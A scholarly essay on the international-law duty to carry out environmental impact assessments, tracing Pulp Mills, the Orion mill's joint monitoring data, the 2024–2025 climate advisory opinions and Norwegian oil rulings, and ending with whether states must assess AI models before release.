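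In paragraph 161 of its 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice said it had held in *Pulp Mills* that the duty to carry out an EIA is "a continuous one". But *Pulp Mills* had used the word "continuous" only for monitoring. The difference could matter, because monitoring shows what a project is doing now, while an assessment examines what harm it may do next and how to avoid it. If the duty to assess is continuous, a state may have to assess again when circumstances change. The Court did not develop this idea before holding that Costa Rica's later studies could not replace the missing assessment.

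The ICJ's account of due diligence supports the duty to monitor. In paragraph 197, the Court gave monitoring private operators as an example of the vigilance a state owes its neighbour. A government that never inspects a factory can't know whether the factory is complying with its permit.

### When does a project need a second assessment?

The Court applied the ordinary rule of prior assessment to new construction when it required Costa Rica to assess any further risky works on its road.

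Nicaragua had promised a new study before any substantial expansion of its dredging. The Court did not say that customary law required this study, but it did say that the dredging was unlikely to change the wetland's ecological character "unless it were to be expanded". After that remark, Nicaragua could hardly expand the dredging without at least screening for the risk. Neither the promise nor the judgment defines "substantial".

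In both examples the trigger is a change to the project. The judgments do not cover a project that stays the same while monitoring shows that the original assessment was wrong. The Court came closest in *Pulp Mills*, where it remarked that Argentina and Uruguay should review the water-quality standards set by CARU, their joint river commission, if those standards turned out not to reflect the characteristics of the river. It would be strange if a state had to correct a faulty standard but could keep relying on an assessment it knew to be faulty, and a court might well treat such reliance as a lack of due diligence.

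The Orion mill soon raised the harder question of how much an activity can change before it counts as a new one. The same question would arise for an AI model that its developer keeps updating. UPM, the Finnish company that now owned the mill, asked to produce 1.3 million tonnes of pulp a year there, when its permit allowed 1.1 million, according to Reuters' *Argentina slams a decision by Uruguayan President Jose Mujica to increase production* (2013). Officials from Argentina and Uruguay met but could not agree, and in October 2013 Uruguay provisionally allowed 1.2 million. UPM said it could achieve this without further investment in the production process, although it was expected to install a cooling system for its waste water, as ipw's *UPM* (2013) reported.

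Uruguay approved the rest of the increase in June 2014, after the mill met extra environmental conditions. Argentina's foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, complained that Uruguay had broken off the consultation procedure in the river treaty the previous October. He announced that Argentina would go to the Court immediately, according to MercoPress' *Argentina on the war path against Uruguay following re-ignition of pulp mill* (2014). He had said much the same in 2013. The Court has never ruled on a second case about the mill, so it has not decided whether an 18 per cent increase in output requires a new assessment. The effect on a river depends on how much waste goes into it, and more pulp can mean more waste even if, as Uruguay could have argued, nobody was building anything new.

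### Twelve visits a year

In *Pulp Mills*, the Court said both countries had to enable CARU to keep monitoring the river and assessing the mill's impact on it. Uruguay also had to keep monitoring the mill and make sure it complied with national and CARU standards. These duties came from the 1975 treaty, and the Court stated them at the end of its reasoning, not in its formal orders.

During the case, each country had sampled the water on its own side of the river. The presidents replaced this with joint monitoring in July 2010 (*Agreement signed by the Presidents of the Argentine Republic*, United Nations, 2010), and their governments settled the details a month later. CARU's scientific committee may enter the mill up to 12 times a year with Uruguay's environment agency, which takes every sample in duplicate and gives the committee one copy. The committee also monitors the mouth of the Gualeguaychú,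 a tributary on the Argentine side, so both countries are under inspection.

The United Nations' *Agreement by exchange of notes between the Argentine Republic and the Eastern* (2010) states the aim as "early warning" when the mill or the river fails to meet the applicable standards. The committee reports to CARU every month, and the results are supposed to be public, but the agreement sets no deadline for publishing them.

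CARU (2016) released the first jointly published results in October 2016. They covered visits from June 2011 to July 2015, so the public waited more than five years for the earliest results. The committee could not check whether the mill had met its limits on pollution per tonne of pulp, because the production figures it had requested did not arrive in time.

CARU's *Informe de incumplimientos normativos reportados en el monitoreo de los efluentes* (2025) provides a longer record, listing breaches found in 122 rounds of monitoring between June 2011 and December 2021. The mill's discharges broke quality standards 12 times. On two days in 2015, for example, the waste water was above 37°C, while the report gives the limit as 30°C. The most alarming entry is a chromium reading from August 2017 that was 220 times the limit. The report gives no explanation for this reading and no account of what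 was done about it.

The total of 12 is probably too low. According to the 2016 summary, inspectors found solid material in the outflow channel several times before May 2014, but the 2025 list includes none of these findings. The mill installed screens in 2014 and the problem disappeared for a while, which is the clearest example in these reports of monitoring leading to a repair. But inspectors found solid material again in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

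The same report counts 505 readings outside the standards at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú. The standards there are mainly those for drinking-water sources and bathing, so this count does not show that the tributary is dirtier than the mill's waste water.

The monitoring also cannot show whether the mill meets limits set as monthly averages. The committee samples the mill's waste water on one day a month, combining four portions taken an hour apart, and assumes that the day is typical. On ten of the sampled days in 2011–2021, the discharge exceeded the level allowed as a monthly average, eight times for phosphorus and twice for organic matter that uses up oxygen. Phosphorus exceeded it again in April 2023. CARU acknowledges that it has too few results to calculate a true monthly average.

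### A dispute about water fleas

The committee's members disagreed about the 2023 results, which are in CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2026). Under CARU's rules, waste water discharged into the river must not be toxic to aquatic organisms. A laboratory tests this by putting young water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) into samples for 48 hours. From January to October, all the fleas survived in undiluted waste water.

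In November, undiluted waste water killed or immobilised 23 per cent of the fleas in one test and 47 per cent in a repeat, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in clean water. Fleas in some diluted samples did worse than those in the undiluted ones, which is odd if the waste water was the cause. In December, the figures for undiluted waste water were 17 and 40 per cent. The laboratory thought that something in both months' samples was affecting the fleas' survival.

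Three of the four committee members concluded that the waste water had been toxic, because the difference from clean water was statistically significant. The fourth, Eugenio Lorenzo, disagreed because under CARU's definition, acute toxicity is usually measured by the dose that kills half the test animals, and undiluted waste water had never killed half. A Eugenio Lorenzo is listed in the *Pulp Mills* judgment as a technical consultant on Uruguay's team. But the committee did not split purely along national lines, since each country nominates two members and the majority must have included at least one from each.

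The majority has the better argument about the rule's purpose, which is to protect living things in the river. Lorenzo's reading is closer to the definition, although the word "usually" allows exceptions. The report included both views without choosing between them, but the Noticias Ambientales headline, *A binational report confirmed that the Botnia factory polluted the Uruguay River*, presented the divided finding as confirmed.

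### Were the predictions right?

The monitoring data can be used to check part of Uruguay's forecast. In February 2005, its environment agency predicted that the mill would discharge 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year. The 12 samples from 2023 average about 45 kg of phosphorus and 155 kg of nitrogen a day. Over the 360 production days that CARU assumes, that is roughly 16 tonnes of phosphorus and 56 tonnes of nitrogen. The phosphorus forecast was fairly close, but the nitrogen forecast was more than three times too high, even though the mill was producing almost 1.3 million tonnes of pulp by then.

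Twelve days are a small sample, and they tested only predictions of the mill's discharge, which is much easier to predict than its effect on a river that already has too much phosphorus and frequent algal blooms. The 2016 river results show little about that effect. Iron was often above the standard, and oils, phenols and dissolved oxygen sometimes failed theirs, but the published summary did not separate the 32 sampling points, so readers could not compare the water upstream of the mill with the water downstream.

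As a condition of its approval, the agency had also required the company to compensate for any increase in the critical pollutants, because the river was already in poor condition. In April 2008, Botnia agreed with the state water company on a plan for treating the sewage of Fray Bentos, and the Court relied on this compensation when it rejected Argentina's complaint about phosphorus. To check whether the plan worked, someone would have to measure how much less phosphorus was reaching the river from the town, in addition to sampling the mill's waste water.

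One mill is little evidence about assessments in general. *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (Ralf Buckley, 1991) compared numerical predictions in impact statements from across the country with what happened. The average accuracy of the predictions Buckley could test was 44 per cent, which measures how close they came, not the share that were right. Accuracy was 33 per cent where the impact was worse than predicted, and 53 per cent where it was as predicted or milder. The audit is 35 years old, and modelling has improved since. But Buckley could test only predictions that were specific enough to check and that someone had followed up with measurements, so the figures leave out vague predictions and those that nobody followed up.

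### What the law leaves open

In *Pulp Mills*, the Court required monitoring but did not specify who must do it. It accepted data from government agencies, a university team and Botnia itself. Because the duty of vigilance falls on the state, a government can probably let the company take the samples, as long as it checks them. Customary law does not clearly give the neighbouring state a right to take part. Argentina's scientists can enter the mill because of the 2010 agreement.

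The Court also did not say how often a state must monitor. Under the due diligence standard, the schedule should probably suit the risk and the permit's limits. One sample a month may be enough to follow a slow trend, but it could easily miss a two-day spill.

The Court also did not say whether the state must share its results. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much greater access to the facts about the mill's discharges. The Court replied that Argentina had produced plenty of data itself, and that Uruguay's material was either public or available to Argentina during the proceedings. A neighbour that has not sued cannot get material through proceedings. Even an explicit promise to publish may not achieve much without a deadline. The committee's report on the river near the mill in 2019, *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (González, Juárez and colleagues, 2024), appeared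 about five years later, and the committee's 2023 results for the mill came out in 2026. The two governments may have learned of any problems in time from the monthly reports to CARU, but people who fish or swim in the river had to wait for publication.

The most important gap is what a state must do when monitoring finds a problem. One bad reading is not enough for a breach. The Court excused a day in 2008 when chlorinated compounds were at more than twice the limit, but it left open what would count as "a more enduring problem". Under the 2010 agreement, CARU passes the committee's findings to the country concerned so that it can take "the necessary measures", but the agreement does not define these measures or set a deadline for them. A state that knows about repeated breaches and does nothing would probably fail the due diligence test, because it has to enforce its own rules. It is less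 clear whether nine high phosphorus readings, spread over more than a decade, amount to a repeated breach.

The Espoo Convention is more specific than customary law. If two states that are party to it analyse a project after it has been built, and one of them has reasonable grounds to conclude that the project is causing significant cross-border harm, that state must inform the other immediately. The two must then consult on how to reduce or eliminate the harm. Under customary law, a neighbouring state has to argue that due diligence requires these same steps.

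## Does the duty cover risks that are global, cumulative or uncertain?

Argentina and Uruguay could argue about phosphorus because their dispute concerned one mill on one river, and they had two sets of samples. Harm from greenhouse gases is much harder to trace. A coal-fired power station adds a tiny share to the carbon dioxide in the air, which warms every country, and nobody can attribute a particular flood to that station. A government that screened the project by asking whether it alone might significantly harm a neighbour would usually answer no. Every government could give the same answer about every power station, even though the stations together would do a great deal of harm.

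The early cases also involved fairly familiar hazards, since engineers already knew how silt affects a river. A state that plans something new may only suspect that it is dangerous. International courts have addressed these difficulties mainly in three advisory opinions, issued in 2011, 2024 and 2025.

### Harm outside any state's territory

The deep seabed belongs to no country, and companies that want to explore it for minerals need a state to sponsor them. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained what sponsoring states must do. The chamber thought the language on impact assessment in *Pulp Mills* was "broad enough" to cover seabed mining, although that case concerned a river shared by two states. It said the Court's reasoning about harm across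 borders "may also apply" to areas outside national jurisdiction, and that the Court's reference to shared resources might include the common heritage of mankind.

The chamber was cautious about this extension, which made little practical difference at the time because a treaty and the mining regulations already required assessments.

The ICJ was firmer in its 2025 climate opinion. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty of prevention covers only direct cross-border harm, as in the Court's past cases, and that climate change is different because it is global and cumulative (paragraph 134 of the text circulated by the United Nations). The Court relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had mentioned the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". That phrase supports a duty towards places outside any state. But the 1996 opinion was about weapons,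 and the phrase doesn't obviously cover harm that builds up from millions of separate sources, so the Court needed a further argument for that kind of harm.

### Many small causes

ITLOS (2024) considered cumulative harm when a commission of small island states asked what the law of the sea convention requires of states on climate change. It observed that planned activities may be insignificant in isolation but have significant effects in combination with others. In paragraph 365, it said only that Article 206, the convention's rule on assessment, "does not preclude" a study of cumulative impacts, which sounds optional. But two paragraphs later it concluded that any planned activity that may cause substantial marine pollution through greenhouse gases, "including cumulative effects", must undergo an assessment. This applies to private projects as well as public ones.

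The ICJ removed the doubt for customary law in paragraph 276 of its opinion, where it stated that states "must assess the possible cumulative effects" of their own acts and of planned activities under their jurisdiction or control. A risk of significant harm can exist even if it is hard to determine how much of the harm any one state is responsible for. The Court accepted that climate change results from the sum of all emitting activities over time, but it held that an individual activity can still give rise to the duty of prevention.

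This means that a ministry screening a proposed cement plant has to consider the plant's effect combined with everyone else's emissions, as well as its effect alone. Taken literally, this requirement would also cover a new bus route, and no country could carry out a full EIA for every project that burns fuel.

In paragraph 298, the Court said it may be reasonable for states to assess the risk from emissions through "general procedures covering different forms of activities". A government could, for example, study the climate effects of its whole transport programme at once instead of studying each bus route separately. But the Court considered it important that all states also carry out EIAs for "particularly significant" individual projects, using the best available science. It added that these EIAs could reveal previously unknown ways to reduce a project's emissions.

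An individual EIA may also have to cover *downstream effects*, which occur after a product has left the site. For an oil field, these come mainly from the carbon dioxide released when customers burn the oil, often in another country. Burning the oil usually emits far more than producing it, so an EIA that covered only production would leave out most of the harm.

The Court's wording is weaker here than in paragraph 276, where it said "must". Here it "considers it important" that states conduct these assessments, and a reluctant government could call the passage a recommendation. That reading would be risky, because two paragraphs earlier the Court had repeated its statement from *Pulp Mills* that a state has not exercised due diligence if it skips the EIA for a risky activity. The more serious gap is that the Court did not define "particularly significant", in tonnes of carbon dioxide or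 in any other way.

### Suspicions and unknowns

In its 2015 judgment, the Court found that Costa Rica's road carried a risk but did not define risk. In paragraph 275 of the climate opinion, it adopted a definition from ITLOS. Like the International Law Commission's definition, it combines the likelihood or foreseeability of harm with its severity, and it includes risks far in the future. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care the state owes. A small chance of poisoning a city's water supply might therefore require more care than an even chance of making the water cloudy for a week. The Court gave no formula for combining likelihood and severity, so governments must still use their judgement.

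Under paragraph 283, due diligence requires states "to actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to assess how probable and how serious the harm is, with allowance for their different capabilities. This requirement addresses the International Law Commission's old worry that a government could escape blame because it never looked into the risk. The requirement also applies before anyone knows whether a full EIA is necessary, so it gives some support to a duty to screen, which the 2015 judgment had left without a clear penalty.

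Sometimes the research doesn't exist yet, or scientists disagree. Under the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states should not wait for certainty before acting where the damage could be serious or irreversible. The seabed mining regulations made this approach binding on sponsoring states. The ITLOS chamber went beyond the regulations and held that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence. A sponsoring state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

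Treating precaution as part of due diligence avoided a problem of proof. The chamber saw only a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach customary law. But due diligence was already part of the customary duty of prevention, so the chamber did not have to show that states accepted precaution as a separate obligation.

In paragraph 294 of the climate opinion, the ICJ agreed with the chamber's statement about a "sponsoring State" and applied the same words to any state with a duty to prevent environmental harm. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court had conceded only that precaution might be relevant to interpreting a river treaty. ITLOS said in 2024 that precaution may restrict a state's discretion in deciding whether an activity needs an assessment. The ICJ also expected states to show "prudence and caution" when using technologies that pose further risks.

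This does not mean that a government must prove its project safe. The Court refused to shift the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*, and it did not reverse that decision in 2025. A neighbouring state would probably still have to show that the government ignored plausible warnings.

Neither court gave a test for how strong the evidence of a risk must be to count as "plausible". One scientist's concern is presumably not enough and a consensus is presumably more than enough, but the threshold between them is unclear. The Court called the risk from climate change "indisputably established", and set a stringent standard of care partly for that reason. Because that risk was not in serious doubt, the Court never had to apply its rule about plausible indications to weak or conflicting evidence. A later court faced with a truly uncertain hazard will therefore have no example of how to apply the principle.

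### A more general rule

In paragraph 297, the Court concluded that the duty to carry out an EIA for industrial projects with effects across borders expresses "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". The Court had extended the duty beyond industry in 2015, and in 2025 it also stopped requiring that the harm cross a border. An EIA is now one way to meet a broader duty to assess risks, and the study must suit the kind of risk. The wording is still limited to the environment, and anyone arguing for extending the duty to AI would have to overcome that limit.

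As in the earlier cases, the Court did not survey state practice, and in this passage it cited only its own judgments. The 2024 ITLOS proceedings provide better evidence, because the tribunal recorded that most participants thought customary law, as well as the convention, required states to carry out EIAs. Those participants were a wider group than the two governments that agreed on the point in *Pulp Mills*, but they were discussing marine pollution.

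Five weeks after the climate opinion, the Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers, tried to write down the rule for places that no state owns. Its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It defines risk to include both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm. If there are plausible indications that a proposed activity may cause such harm, the state must ensure that someone assesses it "prior to undertaking or permitting" the activity. A state that follows the resolution therefore can't issue a permit until the assessment is done. This deadline is stricter than the one in the road case, where the Court required an assessment only before construction.

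The resolution also covers notification, which is difficult when harm could reach every state. A state that finds a risk must take steps to notify all other states and must make the information public as far as possible. This applies to existing activities as well as proposed ones. The ICJ had been less specific, saying that notice and consultation are "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, for example when a state changes its policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions.

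The Institute cannot make law, and it described its task as the "clarification and progressive development" of the rules, so some articles may go further than states have accepted. The resolution is also not fully independent support for the climate opinion, because its drafters took that opinion into account. Jutta Brunnée, one of the two rapporteurs, had criticised the Court's treatment of procedure and substance in the road case.

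### Does so broad a duty give any guidance?

An advisory opinion does not bind states, but this one carries unusual weight. The Court adopted it unanimously after hearing 96 states and 11 international organisations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The sentence about a more general rule appears in the Court's reasoning, not in the formal conclusions the judges voted on. Even so, a government planning to build something dangerous would be unwise to assume that the Court would ignore that sentence in a real dispute.

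A more practical objection is that the duty has become too broad to guide officials. The Court admitted that applying the elements of due diligence may be "a complex operation". Jochen Rauber makes a related complaint in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud, eds., 2026). The Court said that states must consider future generations when they interpret their obligations, but it did not apply this to EIA. Rauber thinks an assessment should obviously have to cover a project's possible effects on future generations, and he found it somewhat disappointing that the Court kept to abstract principle.

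Brunnée disagrees. In the same collection, she calls the requirements of due diligence "remarkably concrete". *Doing the utmost* (2025), a post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog, likewise argues that lawyers can no longer treat due diligence as subjective or indeterminate. Its main evidence is the list of factors in the recent climate opinions, which includes the science, the state's capabilities, the urgency of the risk, international standards and whether the state carried out an assessment.

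A government that had considered none of these factors would have a hopeless case, but the list doesn't settle how much weight each one has. An energy ministry could read the climate opinion and still not know whether a medium-sized gas field needs its own climate assessment, or how far into the future the study should look. Brunnée's description fits the general duty to regulate emissions better than it fits EIA. On assessment, the opinion identifies which risks governments may not leave out, but they have to look elsewhere for the details.

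### Norway's oil fields

European judges soon used the opinion in disputes over Norwegian oil. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided in October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights considered ten licences that Norway had granted in 2016 for oil exploration in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations complained that the government had not properly assessed the climate effects, including those of burning the exported oil.

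The European Court based its decision on the right to private and family life, and cited the ICJ and ITLOS opinions as support. It held that before authorising a potentially dangerous activity, a state must carry out an adequate and timely assessment in good faith, using the best available science. For an oil production project, the assessment must at least estimate the emissions, including those from burning the oil at home and abroad. The authorities must then consider whether the project is compatible with their obligations on climate change, and consult the public while all options are still open. The Court's summary of paragraph 298 of the ICJ opinion was firmer than the original, which found it "reasonable to expect" an assessment of downstream effects, whichever procedure the state chose.

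The European Court agreed that the 2016 process had not been fully comprehensive, but still ruled for Norway. A company that explores for oil cannot extract it until the government approves a development plan, and the government had promised to assess the emissions from burning the oil at that stage. The government had estimated possible production when it opened the south-east Barents Sea to exploration, but Norway's Supreme Court discarded the figures as uncertain. Waiting for a development plan should allow a better estimate, but by then the company will have spent money on finding the oil, and refusing permission will be harder.

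Seventeen days later, the Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025) ruled on three North Sea fields, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, whose development plans Norway had approved. The operators' original reports did not cover the emissions from burning the oil and gas. After losing in a lower court, the government received supplementary studies from the companies and decided in 2024 to let the approvals stand.

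The Norwegian judges held that the assessment must use gross emissions. A net figure subtracts the oil that other countries would supply if Norway produced less, so it can make a large field look almost harmless. The developer may add a net analysis but can't substitute it for the gross figure. The state also can't assess each field separately and ignore their combined emissions. These two rules stop a government from dismissing each project because its share of global emissions is small.

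Both rules came from the European Union's EIA directive, which also applies in Norway. The Borgarting Court of Appeal mentioned the ICJ only briefly, saying the requirements help to fulfil Norway's international duty to prevent harm to the climate. The case is therefore good evidence that courts can review cumulative and downstream effects project by project, but weaker evidence that customary law would be specific enough for such review without a statute.

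The remedy went further than the one Nicaragua received in the road case. According to the law firm Schjødt, the judges declared the 2024 decisions invalid and ordered the state to reprocess the applications within six months of the judgment, or within two months of a final judgment. They did not order work at the fields to stop.

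## Could the duty apply to AI models?

No international court has decided whether a state must have an AI model assessed before a company releases it. Anyone who thinks so has to build the case from rulings about rivers, the seabed and the climate. The argument has four premises:

1. A state must take proper care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states.
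2. This duty covers more than harm to the environment.
3. Some AI models carry a risk of such harm.
4. A state that allows a risky activity without first assessing the risk has not taken proper care.

If all four are true, a state that hosts the developer of such a model must make sure someone assesses the model before release, and must keep checking it afterwards.

The first premise is settled law for environmental harm. The fourth is nearly as secure, because the ICJ stated it in *Pulp Mills* and repeated it in the 2025 climate opinion. Both times the Court was discussing the environment, but its reasoning also supports at least some serious assessment of software, if not a full EIA.

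That leaves the second premise, which is a question of law, and the third, which is mostly a question of fact. A lawyer could avoid the second premise by considering only environmental harm that AI helps to cause. A lawyer could also defend it with the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions in its waters, or rely instead on the duty to protect human life.

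### Environmental harm caused with AI

If someone used an AI model to work out how to override a chemical plant's safety systems, and solvents poured into a river that flows into the next country, the damage would be ordinary transboundary pollution with a new cause. The Court's 2025 formula refers to "risks to the environment" without saying what kind of activity must create them, so its wording does not exclude the release of a model.

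A pathogen made with a model's help could also fit. If it killed cattle or wild birds across a border, the harm would plainly be environmental. The case is less clear for a disease that affected only people, but the Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the environment represents people's living space, quality of life and health.

A court could accept this version of the argument with the smallest change in the law, so a cautious lawyer would start here. But a state would then have to find out whether a model could help someone poison a river, and not whether it could help someone cut off a neighbouring country's electricity, even though a power cut in winter could kill more people. The same team could probably test a model for both dangers, so a government that took the narrow duty seriously might well end up testing for both.

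### The argument from *Corfu Channel*

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter in a handbook on AI and warfare, that international law already requires states to take care over AI. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in many separate rules, and identify two rules that apply generally. One is the *Corfu Channel* principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The other is the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, which they call the no-harm principle.

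The *Corfu Channel* principle can apply without physical damage, and the harm does not have to be significant. However, someone must infringe another state's rights, for instance by interfering in its elections, and the host state must have known or had reason to know. Coco and Dias think that states often meet this knowledge requirement for AI, because researchers have documented that models fail in situations they were not trained for. In their example, state A lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained to recognise, and state A should have known that it could fail.

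That is a good argument for a duty to stop known misuse, but a weaker one for a duty to investigate. The Court held Albania responsible for what it knew, but didn't say it had to search its waters for mines. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, notes the Court's warning that a state does not necessarily know of harmful acts just because they originate on its territory.

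The no-harm principle is more useful for assessment because it applies as soon as there is a risk. A state also has to keep up with scientific developments, so it cannot argue that it was never told of the risk. But the modern cases on this principle concern pollution and other environmental damage, which makes it harder to extend to AI models.

Coco and Dias reply that the principle is older than environmental law and grew out of disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. Ridings (2024) likewise traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property, in a proposal to the International Law Commission titled *La diligence due en droit international*. The *Alabama* arbitration, for example, was about warships. The Commission's 2001 articles protect people and property as well as the environment,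 so it is hard to argue that international law lets a state be careless about all non-environmental harm.

There is less evidence that the no-harm principle covers harm without physical effects. Coco and Dias quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's special rapporteur in 1983, who denied any intention to limit the subject to "questions of an ecological nature". But the same sentence refers to activities involving the physical uses of territory, so he was not arguing for a duty to prevent propaganda or data theft. Coco and Dias also cite claims for anxiety about possible nuclear damage, but that anxiety has a physical source. Another of their examples is a 1936 broadcasting treaty that required its parties to prevent incitement to war, but a treaty duty is not necessarily custom. On this evidence, the no-harm principle probably covers an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. It is doubtful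 that it covers a disinformation campaign, although Coco and Dias include one.

### Would a wider duty to prevent harm include a duty to assess?

Even if the duty of prevention extends beyond the environment, the duty to assess might not. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, suggested such a division to the Commission in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*. Under his proposal, the no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, and the prevention principle would be its environmental version, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to conduct an EIA. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. An AI model that threatened a foreign power grid would then fall under the no-harm rule, which would not itself require an EIA.

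In *Pulp Mills*, the Court based the duty on due diligence and on the widespread practice of carrying out EIAs. The due diligence argument can arguably apply to AI even without such a practice. If taking proper care of a river includes finding out what a mill will discharge, then taking proper care of a power grid seems to include finding out what a model can do.

A related objection is that due diligence is only a standard attached to other rules, so nobody can breach it without breaching one of them. UNIDIR lists this as one of at least three readings, alongside a principle of international law and a stand-alone obligation. The notice for a lecture by Penelope Ridings on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast includes the question of whether the Court's climate opinion allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or kept due diligence as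 a standard attached to particular duties.

The objection is correct, but Coco and Dias accept it and still reach their conclusion. The standard of due diligence has to attach to a rule, and the no-harm principle is such a rule. They cannot derive a duty to assess everything dangerous from the term "due diligence" alone.

State practice on cyberspace is probably the best evidence against extending the duty to AI through custom. In a 2015 UN report, government experts agreed only to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. A 2021 report added that the norm creates no duty to monitor all such activity. According to UNIDIR, states still disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. So when governments considered harm that travels through software, they did not jointly accept what the International Court of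 Justice requires for rivers. The comparison is imperfect, because monitoring everything that happens on a country's networks is a far greater burden than testing a few powerful models before release.

### What Coco and Dias want states to do

Coco and Dias argue that a diligent state should ensure that any AI technology it develops, buys, sells or uses undergoes "thorough and continuous impact assessments", from the early stages of conception to deployment. They also argue that, before deployment, the state should satisfy itself that the system is predictable enough.

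The proposal is looser than it first appears, because it mostly uses "should" and treats impact assessment as one of several measures that can count as diligent behaviour, alongside human oversight, regulation and training. It mainly concerns systems that governments make or acquire themselves. For commercial algorithms, it calls for an audit by an independent body as part of approval for use. The phrase "any AI technology" would cover even an app that translates menus, but applying the Court's screening step would fix that.

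Their account of breach also fits poorly with the proposal. They say that a state breaches the no-harm principle only when harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate the victim. If so, skipping an assessment would have no legal consequence until there was a disaster. This view was already hard to reconcile with the finding against Costa Rica over its road when they wrote the chapter in July 2021, and the climate opinion has made it harder. Elsewhere in the chapter, they treat the EIA as a specific result the law requires, which is closer to what the Court has held.

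The most helpful example for extending the duty to AI models comes from the law of war. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law. Many lawyers regard this rule as customary. It shows that states have accepted a duty of prior assessment outside environmental law. But it applies only to weapons and to the means and methods of warfare. It also requires a state to examine normal or expected uses, not every possible misuse, and misuse is the main worry with a general-purpose model.

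### The duty to protect life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Their argument does not rely on neighbourly relations between states. They first argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that it now extends to any threat to humanity's existence, even without scientific certainty. They then argue that the right to life gives effect to this principle, so states must take active steps against the threat. Compulsory testing of models before release would be one obvious way to regulate, but the duty they defend is much wider than a duty to assess.

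The first step is less certain than the second. Calling precaution a general principle avoids having to prove that it is custom, but a court would still have to accept that it is a general principle. In *Pulp Mills*, Judge Cançado Trindade accepted this, but the majority did not.

The argument may not need that step. Human rights bodies already require states to protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. In the Norwegian oil case, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the right to private and family life to derive a duty to assess dangerous activities beforehand. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that threatened people's lives.

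This approach has a clear advantage over the others because it does not require anyone to show that the harm would cross a border. A state owes human rights duties to its own population, so it would owe a duty to the people who live next to the laboratory as well as to those abroad.

People in other countries are harder to cover, because human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must also regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. That would cover many AI risks, but the committee's comments do not bind states. The United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but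 never ratified it.

### Assessing beforehand or paying afterwards

Two works from 2026 on cross-border AI harm propose measures other than prior assessment. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that scholars and regulators have focused too much on prevention and neglected what happens after someone is hurt. She compares compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, and identifies features that might work for AI, such as liability without fault and pooled funds. She does not design a scheme, because she sees large political and economic barriers to an agreement.

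Part of Tran's argument counts against relying on assessments. She says that some harms from AI emerge only when people use a system in the real world, so even a sophisticated prior study will miss them. That is surely right, and it is a reason to keep monitoring after release. But models should still be tested before release, since a test that misses some dangers may find others. Tran also accepts that a catastrophic harm would be more than any single state could remedy, so compensation would not be enough.

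*From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, discusses AI-enabled influence operations, cyber operations and surveillance that put pressure on another state without amounting to a use of force. It proposes that a state could fulfil any due diligence obligations it has by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. Those companies might have to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access. These precautions are taken before harm occurs, but they concern who is using the computers, so a developer could comply with all of them and still release a model that no one had assessed.

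Of these four works, only the chapter by Coco and Dias makes a detailed case for assessing AI in advance as a matter of international due diligence.

### Harm that passes through other people's hands

A pulp mill pollutes a river by operating normally, whereas in most of the worrying scenarios for an AI model, a person has to decide to use it for a crime. That person may live in a third country and have no connection with the developer.

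The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary discusses a similar case, a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the explosives will go off by accident, because that risk arises from the nature of what is stored. They do not cover the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war, because stockpiling does not itself have that consequence. By analogy, the articles would not cover a model that explains to a terrorist how to make a toxin, but they would come closer to covering one that opened the wrong valve by itself while running a chemical plant. Even that is uncertain, because the Commission required the activity itself to have a physical quality, and it is debatable whether releasing software has one.

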